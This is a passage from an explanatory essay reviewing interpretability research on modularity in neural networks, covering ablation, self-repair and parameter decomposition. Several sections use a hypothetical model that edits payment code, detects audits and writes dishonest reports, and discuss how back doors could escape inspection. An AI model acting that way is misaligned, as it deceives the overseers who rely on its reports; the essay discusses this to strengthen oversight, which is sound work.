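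Weights also don't show which inputs occur. The signal a weight carries depends on how active the sending neuron is, so a small weight from a neuron with huge activations may carry a strong signal, while a large weight from a neuron that is never active carries none. In the payment example, two groups of neurons might be tightly linked only through neurons that respond to Portuguese poetry. Those groups would be separate for someone who wants to know how the model edits code.

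A more basic problem is that a computation may not belong to particular neurons. For example, two neurons might receive x and y, and output 2x + y and x + 2y whenever both are active. In the graph, each input affects both neurons, so the graph gives no way to separate them. But the sum of the outputs is 3(x + y) and their difference is x − y, so the pair performs two independent computations, one on the sum of the inputs and one on their difference, and each uses both neurons. Researchers call such combinations of neurons directions. Networks can also represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, which is known as superposition. A graph of individual neurons can therefore miss modules that a search among directions would find.

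### Communities in language models

Newer studies replace the raw weights with links that avoid some of these problems. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped whole weight matrices in three Llama-family models. They used 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT label the skills each question required, choosing from 53 skills such as working memory and planning. For each set, they pruned the model to find which matrices mattered most for those questions. Two matrices were strongly linked if they mattered for the same skills.

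The resulting communities had distinct mixtures of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, the groups matched standard categories such as memory and language no better than chance. Training only the matrices in the community most relevant to a task did not clearly improve accuracy over training the same number of randomly chosen matrices, and training all the matrices worked best.

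This suggests that skills are widely spread through these models, but the test was crude. The "random" matrices were of the same type as the originals and only a layer or two away, so they may have had similar functions. The links also record only shared use, so two linked matrices could serve the same skills without affecting each other.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, returned to the weights but used a measure that rescaling cannot change. A language model's attention heads and neurons communicate through a shared channel that each reads from and writes to. Wang's coupling coefficient measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the directions one component writes to line up with the directions another reads from. It divides out the size of both sets of weights.

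In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 47% of pairs of attention heads lined up significantly better than chance, and about 42% significantly worse. In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs differed significantly from chance in either direction. In the two models whose training Wang followed, the strong couplings appeared within the first thousand training steps, and the unusually weak ones appeared only afterwards. Training therefore seems to insulate some parts of a network from each other as well as connect others, though Wang does not establish why.

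Wang kept only the exceptionally strong links between GPT-2's 144 attention heads and found five communities. Each spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so inspecting the model layer by layer would split all of them.

One community of 30 heads contained all five heads already known to copy text from earlier in a prompt. Freezing the outputs of the whole community at their average values removed 94.7% of the model's copying ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Freezing only the five known heads removed 60.8%, so the community also included relevant heads that studies of individual heads had missed. Wang ablated only this community because its function was known in advance. The result therefore doesn't show that the other four communities have functions of their own.

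The map also shows only which connections the weights permit, not the signals that pass through them when the model processes real text. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied these signals in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and linked neurons that were important on the same prompts unusually often.

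Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons, one of which makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". This group consists of six neurons in six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. They measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, with zero meaning no change. Removing the six neurons gave a median change of 4.99. Removing all the other neurons in those layers, except four that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, gave a change of only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing because the others compensated, so an inspector who tested neurons one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered.

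Groups like this account for a small part of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues looked for prompts on which a group of at most 128 neurons was necessary and sufficient for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction. They found such a group for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. Most groups handled stock phrases or made particular words more or less likely. An overseer would probably care most about retrieval and computation, which made up only 2.9% of the prompts covered by the groups they classified.

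The true share could be higher, because the method covers only the last position in a prompt and, at each level of detail, puts each neuron in just one group. It can therefore miss computations that span several words or share neurons. But it might be missing little if most of the model's work is spread over many neurons.

### Do separate modules do separate jobs?

Even a network with modules built into its wiring may not divide its work between them. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two groups of 100 neurons. Each group had dense internal connections and received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and signal to the other group only whether it was odd or even.

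Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the groups. For this design, modularity Q is ½(1 − p)/(1 + p), which has a maximum of 0.5. They then measured specialisation in three ways:

- how well a small readout, retrained on one group's output, could identify each digit
- which group contained the weights most useful for recognising each digit
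- how far a group's activity stayed the same when only the other group's digit changed

The readout and activity measures of specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than 100 connections each way. The weight measure rose gradually, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35, which would normally count as clearly modular, could have little or no specialisation.

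For two equal groups like these, the share of connections that cross between them is 0.5 − Q, so a Q of 0.35 means that 15% cross. In Filan and colleagues' pruned, fully connected networks, which were divided into 12 clusters, between 68% and 74% of the link weight left its cluster. The figures aren't directly comparable, because 12 clusters have many more boundaries than two. But with that much weight leaving the clusters, there is little reason to assume that they had separate functions.

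In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the test with smaller groups and again found only weak specialisation, even when Q was above 0.4. Specialisation was stronger when neurons or connections were scarce, and when one digit gave no clue to the other. It could also change while the network was running, dropping as soon as the groups began to communicate if they had many connections between them.

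These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman caution that Q may be the wrong measure of structure. They also acknowledge that, because they studied only the two groups of neurons they had built, they could have missed specialised sets spread across both.

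## Disabling parts of a network to test their independence

Sparsely connected groups of neurons can still perform much the same function, as in Béna and Goodman's networks. A more direct test of whether parts of a network have separate functions is to disable one part and see which abilities suffer.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists use brain injuries to test whether two abilities are independent. Suppose a patient loses her grammar after an injury but can still do arithmetic. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or grammar may just be more fragile, so that most injuries would damage it first. If a second patient, injured elsewhere, can't do arithmetic but speaks normally, the fragility of grammar can't explain both cases. This pattern is called a double dissociation. In a neural network, it means that disabling part A harms function A but not B, and disabling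 part B does the reverse.

Two parts of a network may influence each other even when there is a double dissociation between them, and the dissociation doesn't measure how strong that influence is. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that language shapes how people process what they see, even though language and vision are dissociable.

Researchers first found separate functions in small networks. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks on a range of simple cognitive tasks and found clusters of neurons whose removal mainly harmed particular tasks. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise both faces and objects had developed a separate part for each. Results for language models were less clear. In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues located neurons that language tasks depend on, but their method gave mixed results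 for reasoning.

### Choosing which neurons to disable

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each model has more than a million neurons of the type they studied. That is too many to disable one by one, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every neuron at once.

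The method needs pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, so its preference for "are" is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The importance of neuron i is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × gᵢ

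where z is the neuron's activation on each prompt, and the gradient g is how much the preference changes for each unit of change in that activation.

If a neuron's activation is 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and its gradient is 0.2, it scores 0.4. Another neuron may react far more strongly to the plural, but it scores zero if it has no effect on the verb. The formula assumes that the preference changes linearly, so Han and colleagues also changed the activations of the top-scoring neurons and measured the effect.

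### Forty-six tasks in six models

The 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Han and colleagues chose these domains because each is thought to rely on a different network in the human brain. For each task, they selected the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The neurons selected for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if the tasks were from the same domain and by 3.0% if they were from different domains.

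They then disabled one task's neurons while the model performed another task. To do this, they gave the model the second task's original prompt but replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with their values on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain | Tasks | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on tasks in other domains | Drop on the domain's tasks when other domains' neurons are disabled |
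|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The values in the last two columns are small compared with those in the third, as a double dissociation requires. The differences are statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.074 in one direction and 0.146 in the other). Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the overall figure of 25.9 because it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If all four domains count equally, the average drop is about 19 points.

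However, swapping activations is a questionable test of independence. The prompts "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" have the same grammar, so neurons that handle grammar probably have similar activations on both. Swapping those activations would change little even if the model needed those neurons to read the question. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting each neuron to its average activation in one version and to zero in another.

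| Domain | Swapped: same domain / others | Set to average: same domain / others | Set to zero: same domain / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is still greater within each domain, so the swap alone doesn't explain the separation. But the damage is much smaller overall. Setting a physical reasoning task's neurons to their average lowers scores on the other physical tasks by only 1.8 points.

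*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a scale that helps explain the difference. On this scale, +1 is a neuron's normal signal, 0 is the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and −1 is its value on the opposite prompt. A swap therefore moves the signal from +1 to −1, twice as far as neutralising it to 0. Accuracy can fall by much more than twice as much, because an answer changes only when the model's preference crosses zero. Han and colleagues' main figures therefore show how much these neurons can mislead the model, which is a larger effect than removing their information would have.

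The separation also weakens as the groups of neurons grow. When Han and colleagues swapped the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them, a ratio of 2.6, compared with 9.0 when they swapped the top 0.1%. The most important neurons are fairly specialised, but there is no sharp boundary between domains along which the network could be divided.

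### Modules that don't consist of whole neurons

Disabling whole neurons can miss functions that are separate but share neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels of modularity to cover such cases:

- **Neuron level:** each function has its own neurons.
- **Rotation level:** each function has its own directions, which are at right angles to those of the other function, like the sum and difference of two neurons in the earlier example.
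- **Linear level:** the directions no longer have to be at right angles. If one neuron outputs x and another outputs x + y, subtracting the first from the second gives y, although no rotation separates x from y.

The levels are nested, so a network that is modular at the neuron level is also modular at the other two levels. At the linear level, Saha and colleagues limit how much more the map can stretch some directions than others.

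They score each separation with a double dissociation index:

index = max(smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop, 0)

In one experiment, networks of 256 neurons received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which to report. Their accuracy was 87.2% on both. Removing the motion directions found at the linear level lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour, while removing the colour directions lowered it to 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. The intended drops were therefore 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended drops 3.6 and 2.6. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended one, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is a strong separation, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and so the intended drops could hardly exceed 37 points. At the other two levels the index was close to zero.

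Saha and colleagues also trained new versions of Yang's multitask networks on 11 tasks. They compared two tasks that should have little in common: reporting the opposite of a stimulus's direction and picking the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output rises smoothly from zero, and others used tanh neurons, whose output stays between −1 and 1.

| Neuron type | Neuron level | Rotation level | Linear level |
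|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that tanh networks lacked modular structure. Searching for better groups of whole neurons in these networks raised the index only to 0.08, but a clear double dissociation appeared when parts were defined more loosely.

Saha and colleagues extended the idea to pretrained vision and language models, where the evidence is weaker. The abstract describes dissociation "under subspace ablation" in these models too, but they were tested only by retrieval, which means checking which images or sentences have similar activations. Saha and colleagues list behavioural tests as a next step.

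Researchers looked for separate directions in the image model Swin-Base for content (what a picture shows) and artistic style. Using these directions, an image's nearest neighbours along the style directions shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours along the content directions. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. With groups of whole neurons instead of directions, both ratios were close to 1.

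Researchers looked for separate directions for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each set of directions from 0 to 1 on how much better it was than the other set at retrieving its own kind of match. A set scored 0 if it was no better and 1 if only it succeeded. Groups of whole neurons scored 0 for both grammar and meaning. At the rotation level, grammar scored 0.85 and meaning 0.48. At the linear level, grammar scored 0.95 and meaning 0.79.

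Good retrieval shows that information can be separated, but not that the model uses it separately. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that explained 77% of the variation in the motion signal, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. An inspector could read the motion signal from that direction but would be wrong to think the network depended on that direction.

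### Could a flexible search find modules in anything?

Searching for the highest Q finds groups even in random networks, and a search over all linear maps might similarly find separations where none exist. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion and colour networks. For each map they had found, they tried 100 random maps with the same amount of stretching. The index averaged 0.0009 for the random maps, compared with 0.261 for the maps they had found. When they shuffled the correct answers and searched again, the index was 0.010.

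The search also failed, as it should have, for pairs of tasks that share most of their computation. The index for these pairs never exceeded 0.06, even with the most favourable settings. In a test with stylised handwritten digits, the method could separate an image's content from its style, but it could not separate the content from the digit's identity, since the content determines the digit.

These controls are fairly convincing, but the search still needs labelled examples of both functions. Someone looking for a back door that nobody has described would have none. Saha and colleagues also separated only two functions at a time, which left a large remainder. Removing the remainder from the motion and colour networks lowered performance on each task by about 15 points, so an inspector who studied only the two named parts would miss structure that both tasks rely on.

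A similar worry applies to Han and colleagues' domains, which might reflect the wording of the prompts. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and by four measures of text similarity, then compared the groups with the four domains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the text measures scored between 0.04 and 0.39. Neuron overlap still tracked the domains after adjustment for text similarity, though the effect was much weaker when the adjustment used the measure based on whole sentences.

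They also repeated the overlap analysis on the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). It answered both versions of a question correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. Neuron overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

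Han and colleagues conclude that the modular organisation depends on a model being able to do the tasks. The comparison is a good check on the method because it shows that the prompts alone don't produce this organisation. But it is weak evidence about when modules form, because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question and so may have had no relevant computation for attribution patching to find.

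### Are these the parts an overseer needs?

Arithmetic, logic and programming all belong to one domain, formal reasoning. For the model that edits payment code, separating that domain from social reasoning would not help the reviewer much in judging whether the code is safe. A model would probably use much the same language neurons to write an honest report and a dishonest one. The reviewer would rather isolate the part that detects an audit, or the part that represents whether the code works.

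Smaller functions may be harder to separate. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers disabled parts of language models to produce errors like those of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They could isolate circuits for distinct language functions, but the circuits for different types of impairment overlapped substantially.

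Ahmad and colleagues' work is closer to being useful for oversight. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Reading a model's verdict on its own code this way would help an overseer, but the experiments used only statements that the models judged correctly, so they don't show what these neurons would do if a model knowingly gave a false verdict.

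### What an average can hide

Han and colleagues' figure of 2.5 points is an average over 1,490 pairs of tasks from different domains. It would be the same if 75 of those pairs lost 50 points each and the rest lost nothing. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely for language, where the average loss is below 0.5 points, but less unlikely for physical reasoning.

Each pair's result is also an average over many prompts, which can hide large variation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads on ordinary text and recorded the change in the correct next word's logit. The effect of disabling the same head varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the prediction improved.

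This matters more to an overseer than to a neuroscientist. If the audit detector affects the payment code on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Han and colleagues also kept only questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so their results give little evidence about how a model behaves when it answers wrongly. A safety test would have to search for the inputs on which one part affects another most, instead of averaging over typical ones.

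### When the rest of the network compensates

Compensation can also make an effect look small, as it did when Shilov and colleagues removed single neurons from their group of six. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled whole layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts. When they disabled middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers call this self-repair.

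*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the smallest GPT-2 model. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". The logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and disabling all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

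If a backup head does nothing until another part fails, no measurement of it in the intact model can distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove this and show that it matters in practice. They tested two ways of ranking the other heads, scoring each by the chance that it ranked a backup head above one that wasn't a backup. Guessing would score 0.5. Attribution patching scored 0.65, and measuring how much each head's importance grew after the first three were disabled scored 0.94. Han and colleagues chose their neurons by attribution patching, so their groups may leave out backups.

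Ahmad and colleagues doubt that any component switches on during self-repair. Suppose one neuron adds 2 logits to the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of what the first adds. Disabling the first neuron removes its 2 logits, but the later neuron also stops subtracting 0.5, so the answer loses only 1.5. This looks like 0.5 logits of repair, even though the later neuron's rule has not changed.

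They tested the idea by gradually varying the signal in the verdict neurons. Of the 81 later directions they studied, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those pushed against it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths well. The same rule held for seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit for choosing a name. If they are right, much of the coupling that self-repair reveals is present all the time, and researchers could measure it by making small changes instead of disabling parts of the network.

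*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar opposition in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between the two outputs, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, was typically between −0.15 and −0.3. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer corrected it. These layers are therefore poor candidates for independent parts.

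McGrath and colleagues had called layers "relatively loosely coupled", because disabling one attention layer noticeably changed only a few later ones. The two results may be compatible, because McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect on a single predicted word, while Patrawala and colleagues compared the full outputs of neighbouring layers. A layer could have little effect on that word and still be strongly coupled to its neighbour.

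Some evidence suggests that self-repair matters less in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed attention heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to choosing the right name. The rest of the network more than made up for the loss in a model with 410 million parameters, but 0.38 logits of the loss remained in one with 12 billion. This is mildly reassuring about Han and colleagues' much larger models, but the evidence comes from a single kind of task.

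A better test of independence would disable two groups separately and then together. If the groups don't interact, the damage to the model's logits from disabling both should equal the sum of the damage from disabling each. If disabling both does much more harm than that, each group was probably compensating when only the other was disabled. Han and colleagues disabled one task's neurons at a time. Testing every pair of their 46 groups would take 1,035 combinations, which is feasible, but testing combinations of every size would take about 70 trillion. Gong and colleagues' method avoids many of these tests by removing one set of parts and then testing each remaining part once, but the inspector still has to know which set to remove first.

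## Splitting a network into removable components

Han and colleagues could not test their groups of neurons in every combination, and whole neurons may be the wrong parts to test. Since 2025, a few researchers have tried to learn the parts from a network's weights instead. They train the parts so that removing any combination of unused ones leaves the output unchanged. Complete success would be strong evidence that the network is nearly decomposable. The most ambitious attempt so far, from 2026, works fairly well when the removals are random but fails badly when a computer search picks the most damaging ones.

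### Three features in two neurons

Neurons make poor parts mainly because of superposition, in which features share neurons along overlapping directions. Suppose a network has to represent three features with two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative. It can give each feature its own direction:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

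Later layers can read a feature by multiplying the neurons' outputs by the numbers in its row, adding the results and treating a negative total as zero. If only A is present, A reads 1 and the others read 0. If A and B are both present, the neurons output 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read only 0.5. Researchers call this interference. It does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features are then rarely present together. Networks can also learn negative biases that suppress small false readings (Gorton and Lewis, 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*).

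Disabling neuron 1 erases feature A and weakens features B and C to 0.75. Disabling neuron 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable. Even the flexible linear maps that Saha and colleagues used can't fully separate the three features, because two neurons allow only two independent directions.

The weights are easier to divide. If three inputs feed these two neurons, each row of the table also lists the weights from one input. Deleting the weights in row A removes A and leaves B and C unchanged. Features that overlap in the activations can therefore have separate weights.

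### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most earlier work on superposition divided up activations, not weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder instead imitates a layer's calculation, predicting the layer's output from its input with a long list of units, only a few of which are active at once.

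These tools have given researchers thousands of readable features, but the tools are substitutes for parts of the network and may be structured differently from the parts they replace. Increasing the number of features often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compared a transcoder that had about 4,000 units per layer with one that had 32,000. They found that 57% of the units in use in the smaller transcoder had more than one close match in the larger. A transcoder with enough units could give every training example its own unit, and would then describe the examples rather than the network.

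### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components. It works on networks that are already trained, unlike methods that train a network with mostly zero weights from the start. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, where they looked for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

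Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that these weights still form a single component. Changing the component changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but deleting it should make no difference on any other input.

Their first method estimated which components mattered most for each input, ran the network with only those, and trained this reduced network to match the original. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with a small error. But every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method impractical for larger networks.

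The second version used much smaller pieces and tested them by removing pieces at random. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied it to the smallest GPT-2 using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found pieces in the first layer that responded only to one athlete's name. Suppressing those pieces made the model much less likely to produce that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other athlete's.

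Random removals were too weak a test for whole language models. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions using random removals, then searched for harmful removals and found some that left the network predicting worse than chance.

### The 2026 method

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore built the search into training. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition. It works as follows:

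1. Split each weight matrix W into many subcomponents plus a leftover: W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which means that it reads the activations along a single direction, V_c, and writes along a single direction, U_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which makes room for superposition.
2. Train a second network that takes the original network's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each token.
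3. Multiply each subcomponent by a strength m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. One with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The leftover always has importance 0.
4. Choose the values of r at random, and also by a search that adjusts them step by step to change the output as much as possible. Train the subcomponents and the importance values so that the output stays close to the original's either way.

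Without penalties, the second network could mark every subcomponent as important. One penalty pushes the importance values down. Another discourages subcomponents that are important too often, since these may combine several unrelated functions.

The rule is stricter than a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once. Such a test could miss two subcomponents that push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, because removing both changes nothing. Under this rule, both count as important because removing either one alone changes the output.

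### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the rule by describing a decomposition that acts as a lookup table. For each training example, they invent a component that produces the right output and label it important only for that example. They add a final component, important nowhere, so that the total equals the original weights. Keeping only the important component on each example gives perfect outputs, but the components don't explain anything about how the network works, and anyone could construct them without studying its internals.

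The problem is visible even in a network that consists of a single weight of 3, which multiplies its input by 3:

| Component | Weight | Important on |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | input 1 |
| Second | 3 | input 2 |
| Last | −3 | neither |

The three weights add up to 3, as they should. The first component alone turns 1 into 3, and the second alone turns 2 into 6, so each explains its own input. But explaining both inputs requires combining the two components, which gives a weight of 6 and doubles both answers.

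The any-combination rule excludes this decomposition, because on input 1 the second component is supposedly unimportant and switching it on should do no harm. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of components that matter for inputs x₁ and x₂, the rule requires that

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

where f(x | S) is the network's output on x when only the components in S are on. A researcher could then merge explanations of single inputs into an explanation of, say, how the network closes brackets, and eventually into one of the whole network.

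### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up "alive", meaning their average importance exceeded a tiny threshold. A typical token used 205 of these, or 2.1%.

Prediction loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 2.71 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 6.7%, and a loss of 2.94 means about 5.3%. The last column shows the share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted as well as the model in that row.

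| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The network still predicts text reasonably well with about 98% of its live subcomponents switched off at each token, which is good evidence of separable structure. But it predicts better when the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are on at random strengths than when they are all off, so together they must contribute something.

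Some subcomponents behave like the well-separated parts Simon had in mind. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32. They sum to 3.19 before rounding, close to the joint drop of 3.22. The two subcomponents therefore contribute almost independently on this prompt, even though one feeds into the other.

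Other subcomponents are more like consumption in Simon's economy. One in the last attention layer affects much of what follows it, probably by setting the typical size of the activations. Removing it destroys the bracket prediction, while removing the other attention-output subcomponents that this layer uses on the prompt only lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.498.

The subcomponents also vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from a different random start, the average similarity between each subcomponent and its closest match was 0.48 for the write directions and 0.52 for the read directions. Identical sets would score 1, and subcomponents from before training scored about 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different decompositions may be equally faithful to the network. If so, two inspectors could decompose the same model differently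 without either being wrong.

### Weak on average, strong in the worst case

The results are much worse for the harmful removals. Bushnaq and colleagues ran new searches on the finished decomposition and measured the divergence between the original network's predictions and the altered network's. A divergence of zero means the predictions are identical. A network that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8.

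The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The search could freely change only what the method had marked as unimportant, yet it made the network far worse than blind guessing.

Because of interference, coupling can be weak on average but strong in the worst case. Suppose that each of the 9,767 live subcomponents that a typical token doesn't use pushes a given output up or down by 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is about 1, but a search that keeps every upward push and removes every downward one raises it to about 49. Many weak links add up, as in Simon's hundred-room building, but here a search has selected the ones that push in the same direction.

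The gap between average and worst case can change how a researcher explains a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895 when everything else is off. They form two pathways, one carrying the information that the princess is female and the other responding to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. But when the search chose the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. An explanation trained to survive such a search needed 150 subcomponents, probably because many of them suppress competing predictions. The six-part account describes the network well when everything else is off, but nobody uses the network in that state.

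Bushnaq and colleagues answer that complete robustness may be the wrong demand. Inactive circuits in superposition always add some noise, and a network in which this noise normally cancels isn't really using those circuits. An unrestricted search over removals could find a combination that turns the noise into a large error, and so disqualify a good decomposition. They propose instead that a decomposition should withstand the removals people might realistically make on the inputs they care about. Someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, is very unlikely to remove the one combination of parts that would badly damage its French.

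This is a reasonable standard for editing, but the figures are still some cause for concern. The search had to use the same values of r for all 128 passages in a batch, so it couldn't tailor them to the quirks of a single passage. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their decomposition is less robust than they would like, and say they don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine.

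Even an overseer who never removes anything may have to consider the worst case, because other people choose the model's inputs. Gorton and Lewis point out that the mathematics behind superposition guarantees accurate readings under random conditions, but not adversarial ones. They argue that interference may be a main cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments in which superposition was enough to make networks vulnerable, but doesn't show that it is necessary. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), vulnerability in one simple model more than tripled as superposition formed, though this alone doesn't establish that superposition caused the increase.

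If interference works this way in language models, a carefully written prompt might combine the same weak effects that the search combined by removing parts. Bushnaq and colleagues searched over removals, not prompts, so their results leave this open. If a prompt can do this, two groups of subcomponents in the model that edits payment code could look unrelated on every ordinary pull request and still interact on one that an attacker designed.

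### Removals that people might make

Evidence about realistic removals is more encouraging. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs and left the rest in one large block. Their 12-layer model had learned to complete two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one line erased its completion and barely changed the model's behaviour on other text, with divergences below 0.01.

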